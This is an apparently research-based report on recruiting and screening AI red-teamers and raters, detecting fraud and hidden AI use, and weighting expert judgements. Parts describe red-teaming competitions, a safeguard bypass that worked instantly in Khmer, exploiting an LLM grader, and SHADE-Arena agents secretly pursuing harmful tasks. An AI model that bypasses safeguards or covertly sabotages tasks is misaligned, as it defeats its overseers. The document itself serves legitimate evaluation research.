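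None of these studies compares success by credentials. Ganguli and colleagues collected their data anonymously, so they could not relate a worker's education to results. Dziemian and colleagues mention that participants' red-teaming experience varied but do not break down the results by it. Sharma and colleagues asked participants how experienced they were but did not relate the answers to success.

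Job descriptions are little help in identifying good red-teamers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls its participants "expert red-teamers", but the competition was open to the public, and Gray Swan's published rules included $5,000 set aside for people who had never succeeded before.

The closest evidence is about self-ratings. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) divided 92 people into two equal groups by how much they said they knew about bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. The group with higher self-ratings generally did better, but the study reports no significance test for the difference. Participants rated themselves on one specific skill, and such ratings tend to be more accurate than broad ones.

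Practice may help too. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who belonged to stereotyped groups struggled at first, then succeeded more often once they had elicited a first harmful output. Part of this rise is automatic, because every attempt before a first success is a failure. The study also reports that their attempts became more sophisticated, which is better evidence of learning.

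Experts also seem to do better than chance. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that attacks assembled by experts succeeded more often against every model than attacks assembled at random from the same components. In the two most vulnerable models, however, expert and random attacks did best in much the same subject areas. The comparison included no novices, so it cannot show how much expertise a person needs.

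A fair comparison between groups of red-teamers also requires giving them the same instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, including 38 that relied on people, with requirements ranging from no stated expertise to professional licences. They then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with an AI attacker, changing only its instructions. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm with lower ones. If people respond similarly, a team of professionals could look better or worse than a team of amateurs only because of its instructions.

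### Two kinds of knowledge

Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers had asked how to make bombs or drugs, but nobody knew whether those workers had the knowledge of weapons or chemistry needed to judge the answers. A confident but useless recipe could count as a successful attack, and a dangerous one could look harmless because it left out steps that a chemist could easily fill in. Even simple outputs can mislead, as when one model supplied a person's name and address and the researchers found that the address did not exist.

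Suppose a skilled attacker can trigger 60% of a model's dangerous answers about chemistry but recognises only 30% of those as dangerous. A chemist can trigger 20% and recognises 90%. Working alone, each reports 18% of the dangerous answers. If the chemist reviews the attacker's conversations, the two of them report

0.60 × 0.90 = 54%.

Sharma and colleagues separated the two jobs differently. They chose the questions in advance and had a language model grade the answers against lists of expected technical points, so participants did not need to know the science. But the grader had trouble distinguishing harmless background knowledge from information someone could use. Participants got their best results mainly by exploiting the grading rather than defeating the filters.

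Red-teaming is likely to get harder. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, expect that people will need more knowledge to judge the risk of answers from more capable models, and more effort to make more robust models fail.

### How do developers recruit outside testers?

OpenAI's outside testers may be academic groups, specialist companies, or individuals with experience of adversarial testing or knowledge of a relevant subject, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The company first decides which risks matter most for a model and then looks for suitable people. Its priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. It also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. The paper explains these choices but gives no figures on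 which testers found the most problems.

For Anthropic's test of weapons filters, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. The invitees included professors, experienced contractors and motivated newcomers. Available time is a sensible criterion because the number of attempts matters so much, and fewer than half of those invited became active. Ethical judgement may be unrelated to skill, but a developer has good reason to want it in people who will learn how to get round its safeguards.

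Other developers rely on open competitions, which let them pay for results without first deciding who is an expert. Reflection and other AI companies sponsored a three-week public contest run by Gray Swan, and Reflection entered its own model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. In October 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page advertised a $300,000 challenge to find new red-teamers "of all backgrounds".

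NIST, the US standards agency, argues that human competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. However, participants in the hijacking competition could see the agent's whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker seldom can. Competitions also attract people with spare time and an interest in prizes, and some of the best-qualified biologists or chemists may never enter.

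### Track record or credentials?

A track record of making systems misbehave is more direct evidence of red-teaming skill than a degree. In 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successes.

Counting successes has drawbacks. Someone who succeeds on 3% of 5,000 attempts has 150 successes, and someone who succeeds on 10% of 500 has 50, but the second person would be the better hire for a short project with limited access to the model. Repetition also inflates the count. The 63 attacks in the largest family were minor variations on one idea, so an evaluator who wants to know how many weaknesses a person can find should count the family once.

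Short records are unreliable as well. If people make 79 attempts each with a 3.2% chance of success per attempt, they will average 2.5 successes, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 from luck alone. Two equally skilled people could easily finish with one success and four successes. Over 4,780 attempts, the average is 152 and the standard deviation is about 12, so a record of that length is a much more reliable measure of skill.

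It is unclear how well success in one red-teaming competition predicts success in the next. Forecasters' accuracy carried over strongly between seasons in the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, but red-teaming methods may go out of date faster as developers fix weaknesses. Gray Swan could test this by tracking returning participants, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. If Gray Swan also asked participants about their education and work, it could use the same data to test whether credentials predict success.

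Credentials are more useful for choosing someone to judge whether an output is dangerous. Specialists clearly outscored outsiders on difficult science questions, so a virologist is a more sensible choice than a successful hacker for checking advice on viruses. But many virologists scored poorly on practical questions in their own field, which is a reason to test the virologist too.

### Do varied teams find more?

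A team benefits from a new member only if that person finds something the others miss. Suppose two testers each find 40% of a system's weaknesses. Together they find 40% if they find the same ones, 64% if their discoveries are independent, and 80% if they never overlap. A weaker tester with unusual ideas can therefore add more to a team than a stronger one who finds the same weaknesses as its best member.

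Some evidence suggests that different people find different attacks. Anthropic's staff found types of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. The crowdworkers also never tried to misuse the models' programming ability, though Ganguli and colleagues thought a group with more subject experts might have. In *Don't Listen To Me*, people who rated their knowledge lower produced more varied attempts, perhaps because they were less influenced by known methods.

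Language skills are the clearest reason to recruit beyond the usual pool. IMDA (2026), a Singapore government agency, reports that in one case from its red-teaming challenge, success took 1.09 hours in English but was immediate in Khmer. This is only one example, and it compares languages rather than testers, but a team working only in English could have concluded that the system was fairly secure.

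Variety may also improve judgements of harm. *STAR* (2024) cites research showing that race, gender and region influence what people find objectionable, and warns that a majority vote can hide the views of a minority with relevant experience. This supports having a varied group of people judge outputs. It is weaker evidence that a demographically varied group produces more varied attacks, and none of these studies measured that effect directly.

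Red-teaming often draws on a narrow range of expertise. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming language models.

Recruiting people because they have experienced a harm can also hurt them. Five participants in the study of stereotyped groups, a quarter of the total, showed signs of possible psychological harm, and the researchers recommended follow-up support. Ganguli and colleagues found that their crowdworkers mostly enjoyed the task, but those workers could choose their topics and avoid any that upset them.

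## How should a screening test for raters be built?

A screening test gives candidates a sample of the work and compares their answers with an answer key. The score is more direct evidence of skill than a degree, provided the key is correct, the questions resemble the job and the test is long enough to distinguish skill from luck. The evaluator also needs to verify who is taking the test, which is hard when people work remotely.

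### Writing the questions

An evaluator should first define the judgement clearly enough that any two competent people would understand it the same way. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of four Google Health teams that used clinicians to label medical images. On one project, half of the labellers interpreted a question one way and half another, which made at least half of the data useless. The labellers had medical training, so stricter credential requirements would not have prevented this.

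The job may also differ from what experts normally do. A doctor assessing glaucoma risk considers the patient's age, family history and eye pressure, but a labeller may see only a photograph of the retina. A good test therefore gives candidates the same information and instructions as the job, just as MATS tested research judgement by having applicants assess a research direction.

To test people who will grade chatbots' medical answers, the evaluator could collect real answers and change the dose in some of them. The evaluator then knows the correct grade for those answers in advance. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the test should include both.

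The mix of safe and unsafe answers in a test also affects candidates' scores. If 20 of 25 answers are safe, a candidate who calls everything safe scores 80%. The evaluator can avoid this by using equal numbers of safe and unsafe answers, or by scoring missed dangers and false alarms separately. Freeman and colleagues warn that experts may under-report a condition that appears more often in the images they review than in their clinic, so candidates should know roughly what mix to expect.

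### Settling the answers

The experts who write the answer key should work separately and give reasons for their answers. Where possible, someone should check those answers against published evidence or known outcomes. If the experts still disagree after comparing reasons, the question has no settled answer and does not belong in a pass-or-fail test.

Faulty keys make a test less informative. If a share e of the keys on two-option questions is wrong, a candidate who is right with probability p will match the key with probability

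p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a rater who is right 80% of the time scores 74% on average, while one who guesses still scores 50%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, and the test needs about 42 questions to separate the two raters as reliably as 25 questions would with a perfect key.

Next, the evaluator should pilot the questions on people who already do the work well and on people who lack the skill. A question that both groups answer equally well doesn't help tell them apart, and one that good raters often get wrong may have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key. Some questions will look useful in a small pilot only by chance, so the evaluator should try the final version on new people.

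### How long does the test need to be?

The length depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose that weaker candidates are right with probability p₁ and stronger ones with probability p₂, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of passing a weak candidate and a 5% chance of failing a strong one. The number of questions needed is about

[1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₂ − p₁)]².

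The square roots measure how much luck affects each candidate's answer to one question, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve.

To separate someone who is right 80% of the time from someone who guesses between two options, the formula gives

[1.645 × (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.3]² ≈ 24.4,

or 25 questions. Separating 80% from 70% takes about 200, mainly because the gap is a third as large and the length depends on its square. At six minutes per question, the first test takes two and a half hours and the second takes 20. If each question has four options instead of two, guessing is less successful, and nine questions are enough to tell a guesser from someone who is right 80% of the time.

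The table shows how often candidates of different accuracy would pass a 25-question test.

| Pass mark | Guesser (50%) | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 17 | 5% | 68% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 19 | 1% | 34% | 78% | 99% |
| 21 | 0.05% | 9% | 42% | 90% |

A pass mark of 17 out of 25 removes most guessers but lets through about two-thirds of people who are 70% accurate. Ranking those who pass by score would not reliably separate stronger raters from weaker ones, because about a quarter of the time someone who is 70% accurate will score at least as high as someone who is 80% accurate. An evaluator could also weight people's answers by their scores, but luck would then affect the weights.

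The best pass mark depends on who applies. If 10 of 100 applicants are 80% accurate and the other 90 are guessing, a pass mark of 17 on a test of 25 two-choice questions lets through nine or ten of the good raters and about five guessers. About a third of those who pass are then guessers. With so many weak applicants, a higher mark may be better, even though it rejects more good raters.

An evaluator can save time by stopping the test as soon as a candidate's result is clear. A standard method is to update, after each answer, the odds that the candidate is skilled, and to stop when the odds pass an upper or lower limit. On average, this takes about half as many questions as a fixed-length test with the same error rates.

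Difficulty matters as well as length, because a question that everybody answers correctly doesn't help rank raters. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) describes fingerprint tests that forensic laboratories use to keep their accreditation. The tests have 10 to 12 questions, most of them fairly easy, and the vast majority of examiners score 100%. Such a test can reveal serious incompetence but can't identify the best examiners.

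### Short tests of forecasting skill

Research on forecasting provides good evidence that a short test can predict accuracy. Measuring forecasters' accuracy directly can take months or years, because the events have to happen first. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tried to predict it from tests that can be scored immediately. These included number series, visual puzzles, and problems that can lead people to treat 9 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10.

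| Tests | Median time | People | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 103 minutes | 170 | 0.70 |
| Larger selection | 38 minutes | 170 | 0.67 |
| Smaller selection | 17 minutes | 170 | 0.61 |
| Full set, second study | not given | 1,194 | about 0.67 |

Merkle and colleagues report negative correlations because they measured error, not accuracy. The 17-minute selection would identify the better of two forecasters about 71% of the time by the formula for pairs, and the full set would do so about 75% of the time, so the extra 86 minutes add little.

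These correlations are much higher than those for hiring methods, partly because forecasting accuracy is easier to measure than job performance. Differences in effort may also raise them. Merkle and colleagues recruited the first group on Facebook, and anyone who rushed through the surveys would probably have done badly on both the tests and the forecasts. The correlation would be lower in a group where everyone tries hard.

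The correlation would also be lower among people who have already been selected. If an organisation admitted the top tenth on a test with a correlation of 0.67, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.35. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests measure weak performers more precisely than strong ones, so they are better for screening people out than for choosing the best.

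Screening tests seem to predict forecasters' accuracy better when they include real forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test with some of these questions that accounts for 75% of the variation in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as "superforecasters", people with a record of exceptional forecasts. However, an organisation that accepted only the top quarter of test-takers would have rejected a third of the superforecasters.

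Merkle and colleagues studied forecasts about subjects such as economics, politics and entertainment, which need little specialist knowledge. Their results don't show that number puzzles would identify people who can spot an error in a chemical synthesis.

### Screening in practice

OpenAI's selection of labellers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria:

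- how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, such as toxic, sexual or violent ones
- how often they agreed with the researchers when ranking several model outputs by quality
- how well they wrote their own responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech about.

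The first three tested the work itself, with flexible pass marks of 75% agreement on the first two and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The fourth was a fairly specific self-rating. The researchers made the final choice subjectively. None of the 19 labellers who answered a later survey had a doctorate, and two had only finished high school.

The labellers' instructions changed after the screening. They had to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Someone good at the first task may be worse at the second, so an evaluator who changes the instructions this much should test the labellers again.

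Researchers can now recruit from groups that a platform has already screened. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited fact-checkers from Prolific's "AI taskers", a pool of people with experience evaluating AI models. They required an approval rate of at least 80% on earlier Prolific studies and mixed in simple attention checks. Four of 424 people failed these checks.

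People who passed still struggled with some tasks. Their judgments of whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously were correct 78% of the time in one set of conversations, 73% in a second and 44% in a third. The third set came from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents secretly try to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one. In the full set of 106 SHADE-Arena transcripts, 71 counted as deceptive, so someone who always answered "suspicious" would have been right 67% of the time.

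The answer key may explain part of the low score. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task, so a participant who noticed a failed attempt and called it suspicious would have lost a mark for a reasonable answer. A screening test that used this key would reject some careful raters.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that suppliers such as Mercor use AI interviews to assess candidates' pace and enunciation as well as their technical answers, and people with PhDs complain that they can see no pattern in who gets hired. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the company rejects the right people.

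### Checking raters with seeded questions

Raters who pass a test may later become careless or misread new instructions. Evaluators can catch this with seeded questions, which have known answers and look like ordinary work.

In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, Khan describes such a system for recordings of calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Three annotators transcribed the calls, translated them and extracted facts such as the diseases mentioned. Each batch of 30 recordings included three that doctors or other trusted people had already annotated. Khan checked the annotators against these recordings instead of measuring their agreement with each other because all three could easily make the same mistake.

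The software saved a copy of the trusted answer when a recording entered a batch, so later edits to the answer key could not change old scores. The pass marks were 85% for transcription and 90% for the other two tasks. Khan calls these marks "educated guesses". Administrators could change them, but only for future work.

An annotator could do at most two batches a day. If each seeded recording were a single right-or-wrong question, it would take about five working days to collect 25 results and about seven weeks to collect 200. Khan's system gathered information faster because it scored each recording on three tasks and gave partial credit. But a few seeded questions a day will reveal a sudden collapse in quality long before they reveal a gradual decline.

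Seeded questions stop working if raters learn to recognise them. Someone who guesses on ordinary questions but has memorised 60% of the seeded answers will average

60% + (40% × 50%) = 80%.

*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that many data labellers share advice in private WhatsApp groups, so there is a realistic risk that raters will share the answers to seeded questions. An evaluator can check for this by comparing raters' scores on old seeded questions with their scores on new ones. In Khan's system, the supply of seeded recordings grew as trusted people annotated more calls, which made the recordings harder to memorise.

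Regular checks seem far from universal, even in medicine. Only one of the four teams that Freeman and colleagues studied monitored labellers automatically, while the other three relied on spot checks. All four put more effort into clear instructions, pilots and training before the main work began.

### When screening rewards conformity

When a test uses the researchers' own opinions as the answer key, it measures how closely candidates agree with them. Suppose the researchers are right about 85% of the questions. A candidate who is right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the researchers', will match the key about 82% of the time. A less accurate candidate, who is right only 85% of the time but shares all the researchers' mistakes, will match it every time.

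This kind of screening is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of methods for training models on human feedback, describes keeping only labellers who agree closely with experts. The same bias can affect an evaluation if one group of labellers both trains a model and judges it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this "perilous", since the model may score well only because it has learned to please those labellers.

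Screening can also remove legitimate disagreement. If 30% of readers find a joke demeaning and the answer key lists it as harmless, those readers lose a mark for an honest opinion. After enough questions like this, few of them will pass. The remaining raters will agree, and the evaluator may conclude that such questions have clear answers when the test has excluded the people who disagreed.

In its account of InstructGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that training on the preferences of labellers who had passed its screening did not guarantee that the model would reflect any broader group's preferences.

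An evaluator can reduce the problem by scoring only questions whose answers rest on evidence or a clear rule. For example, whether a reply contains a threat may have a definite answer even when people disagree about how offensive it is. On contested questions, the evaluator can still check that raters understand the instructions and answer consistently, and report how their opinions differed.

### False identities and inflated CVs

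A screening test is of little use if someone other than the person who passed it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation of Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts on Outlier, a data-work platform owned by Scale AI. Some account holders in rich countries let people elsewhere do the work and split the pay with them. One man who said he managed a team of these workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier replied that it checks every worker's identity and monitors accounts for fraud.

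The groups also advertised accounts on Prolific, so using a pre-screened pool doesn't guarantee who is answering. In a separate investigation, Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real or fake AI training accounts. Neither investigation shows what share of workers use someone else's account.

Multiple accounts also give a weak candidate more chances to pass. A guesser has about a 5% chance of reaching 17 out of 25 on one test, but about a 43% chance of passing at least once after taking ten different versions under ten names.

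Hiring expensive experts does not rule out fraud. According to Forbes' *Mercor's 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026), Mercor employees suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to get past the company's identity checks. Former employees also told Forbes that a manager had signed up two of his relatives as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said it recovered the money.

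False CVs are also a problem in remote hiring more generally. *'Anthony from Staten Island' said he developed a chat tool for Meta* (Gerut, 2025) describes an applicant to an identity-verification company who claimed an impressive AI credential and had invented his entire identity. The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026) reports that one advertisement for a remote job attracted AI-written applications and an impersonator.

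Gerut (2026), in *Half of remote IT job applications now carry North Korean fraud patterns*, gives a much higher estimate of how common such fraud is. The figure, from the hiring start-up Endorsed, counts applications that match suspicious patterns, not proven frauds, and covers IT jobs rather than AI evaluation.

### Undisclosed AI use

Paid experts may also let an AI do their work. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine, describes a Scale AI programme meant to provide Google with experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with spam, including explanations written by GPT models, and many still got paid. Labellers also share tricks on WhatsApp, including using AI models to do the work.

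Hidden AI use spoils a human baseline, because the evaluator is then partly comparing one AI with another. It also harms ratings, though more subtly, because a rater who copies a model will repeat its mistakes. In the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, for example, anyone who had relied on Claude Opus 4 would have approved a mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.

To detect raters who use AI to answer, evaluators could collect four-option questions that a popular model gets wrong and compare each rater's mistakes with the model's. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, a person who makes ten independent mistakes has only about a 1 in 2,800 chance of choosing the model's wrong answer nine or more times. In practice, some wrong answers tempt both people and models, so evaluators should also give the questions to a supervised group without AI for comparison.

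A ban on AI is not always appropriate. Xu and colleagues disabled copying and pasting but let participants consult AI as long as they did not rely on it exclusively. Raters who will use AI on the job should also have it during the test, and the evaluator should record how they use it.

### What can checks catch?

Each check covers only part of the problem.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
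|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live video | An invented name or a face that doesn't match the document | A real person who passes and then hands over the account |
| Confirmation from a university or employer | An invented degree or job | A thief using a real graduate's name |
| Supervised test | A stand-in or chatbot during the test | A different person doing the work later |
| Screen recording | Text pasted from a chatbot on the same computer | A phone, a second computer or another person in the room |
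| Seeded questions | Poor work, whoever does it | Accurate work by another person or an AI |

Supervision works best in person. Kurir's *Skandal u srcu AI revolucije*, a Serbian report on Mercor, describes several people coordinating during one candidate's video interview. Third-party identity verification greatly reduced suspicious applications but did not eliminate them. A report in the AI Incident Database describes fake applicants who used AI to pass coding tests, video interviews and background checks.

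Imperfect checks can still be worthwhile. Fortune (2025) reports that even small obstacles often send North Korean applicants to easier targets. Combining checks also helps. For example, an evaluator could test candidates under supervision, repeat the identity check at unannounced times, and compare each person's later scores on seeded questions with their supervised score. A large drop or an implausible rise would be a reason to investigate.

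Some suppliers already monitor workers closely. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, describes a Mercor job offer that required a background check and monitoring software on the worker's computer.

These checks can also harm honest raters. If 50 of 1,000 raters secretly use AI, and a check flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else, it will flag 45 raters who used AI and about 48 who did not. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as cheating and listed others as "mistakenly banned". A flagged rater should therefore get a supervised retest before the company decides whether to remove them.

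Identity checks also create sensitive records. A breach at Mercor appears to have exposed identity documents along with workers' face and voice data, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. Criminals could use such data to impersonate those workers in later checks.

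## How should the judgements of several experts be combined?

Evaluators usually combine several experts' answers to the same question by averaging them or taking a vote, counting everyone equally. This works well when the experts make different mistakes. More elaborate methods give extra weight to reliable experts or let experts learn from one another, but none dependably removes a mistake that most of the group shares.

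### Equal weighting

Suppose nine experts each estimate how many hours a programming task will take, and each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 hours. If the errors are independent, high and low guesses partly cancel, and the average has a typical error of 10/√9 ≈ 3.3 hours. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, an average of n experts has a typical error of

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

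With ρ = 0.5, nine experts reduce the error only to 7.5 hours, and a thousand would still leave about 7.1.

Majority voting also works better when raters make independent mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, and with 25 raters this rises to 98%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time however many raters there are. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On a misleading question that each rater has only a 40% chance of getting right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15%.

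Experts do share mistakes. Most of those who forecast the pandemic, for example, expected far too few deaths. In the reef study, Hemming and colleagues randomly split participants into eight groups and averaged each group's estimates. Most groups were at least as accurate as the typical individual, but the average of all 58 people who completed the study was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. If people's errors had been independent, the average of all 58 should have had only about a third of the error of a seven-person average.

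One extreme estimate can also distort an average. A participant in the reef study predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then corrected this to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of nine, the original answer would have added almost seven to the average. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that extreme errors are so common in experts' single-number forecasts that averaging more of them may not bring the result closer to a stable value. A median is much safer against such errors because one extreme answer barely moves it.

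When experts give ranges, it is better to average their probabilities than the ends of their ranges. If one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 10 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 90 and 100, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, which neither of them believes. Averaging the probabilities gives each of the original ranges about a 45% chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that this also produces better single-number predictions. Taking the median of the averaged distributions improved on averaging the experts' medians by 46%. Weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%, so most of the gain came without weights.

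### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in full in 1991. Experts answer the questions of interest as well as calibration questions, whose answers the evaluator knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

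These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them in the proportions

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The evaluator counts how often they actually did, which gives the observed proportions s. The distance between the two is

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. For N questions, the evaluator then calculates 2N·I(s, p). If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, this roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance.

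The table shows two experts who each answered ten questions.

| | Below 5% estimate | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% estimate | 2N·I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.56 | 0.31 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

For Expert A, the distance is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.178,

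and multiplying by 20 gives 3.56. Expert B was 90% confident in each range, but eight of the ten true values fell outside.

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the evaluator finds the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If r is the share of this background range that each of an expert's four intervals covers, the information score for the question is

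Σ p × ln(p/r),

and the evaluator averages it over all the questions. With a background range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If Expert A gave ranges like the first and Expert B gave ranges like the second, A would get about 12,000 times B's weight, even though B's ranges were a third as wide. The model is designed this way so that narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

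Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The evaluator tries several cutoffs, scores each resulting combination on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff whose combination scores best. The combined probability for each real question is then the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If an expert with a weight of 0.8 sees a 30% chance that a task takes more than ten hours and one with a weight of 0.2 sees an 80% chance, the combined probability is 40%.

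### Two residents and 93% of the weight

Bui, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2024), in *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, used the model to estimate how likely frail patients were to die within 30 days of surgery. Four Dutch trauma surgeons and five surgical residents, who were still in training, answered 14 calibration questions about death rates in groups of patients. Only two of the nine, both residents, had calibration scores above 0.05 (0.53 and 0.32), and together they received 93% of the weight.

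Across the study's 16 patient descriptions, the estimated risk of death ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weighting and from 12% to 51% with performance weighting. Bui and colleagues suspect that performance weighting underestimates the risk for the sickest patients. The true death rates in the calibration questions ranged only from 3.9% to 33.2%, so a resident could do well on them without knowing how dangerous surgery is for someone with metastatic cancer and kidney failure.

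The two kinds of question also had different formats. Participants answered the calibration questions with three numbers about a large group, but for each patient they only picked a ten-point band such as 20% to 30%. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise using the same format for both, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They think the best calibration questions are about the same subject as the real ones and have answers that become known soon after the experts respond. An evaluator who wants forecasts of AI capabilities could use calibration questions about how new models will score on benchmarks whose results are due next month.

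### Does performance weighting work?

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05. This suggests there is much to gain from identifying the other 25%.

Early comparisons favoured performance weighting, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that they overstated its benefit because researchers tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and with the model's own scoring formula.

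Colson and Cooke (2017) addressed the first problem in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights using about 80% of each study's calibration questions, and scored the combinations on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had the higher average combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

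However, performance weighting scored on average only 1.4 times as high as equal weighting on held-out questions, compared with 3.4 times as high on the questions used to set the weights. On the held-out questions, it was about twice as informative as equal weighting, but its calibration score was only about 75% as high. Its advantage therefore came from narrower ranges, which contained the true value somewhat less reliably. The advantage also depended on having a good expert in the study. It averaged 54% where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 14% elsewhere.

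*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016), a large study for the World Health Organization, shows the same trade-off. Only four of its 72 experts had calibration scores above 0.05. Averaging everyone in a panel equally gave acceptable calibration, but the average information score fell from 1.56 for individuals to 0.51 for panels. Weighting experts by performance raised it to 1.14, although the study tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

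Other held-out tests gave weaker support for performance weighting. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, reset the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the experts are weighted by how well their forecasts fit all ten tosses, they get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail only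 a 32% chance. A removed head also gets only a 32% chance, so the test makes the weighted forecast look worse than it is.

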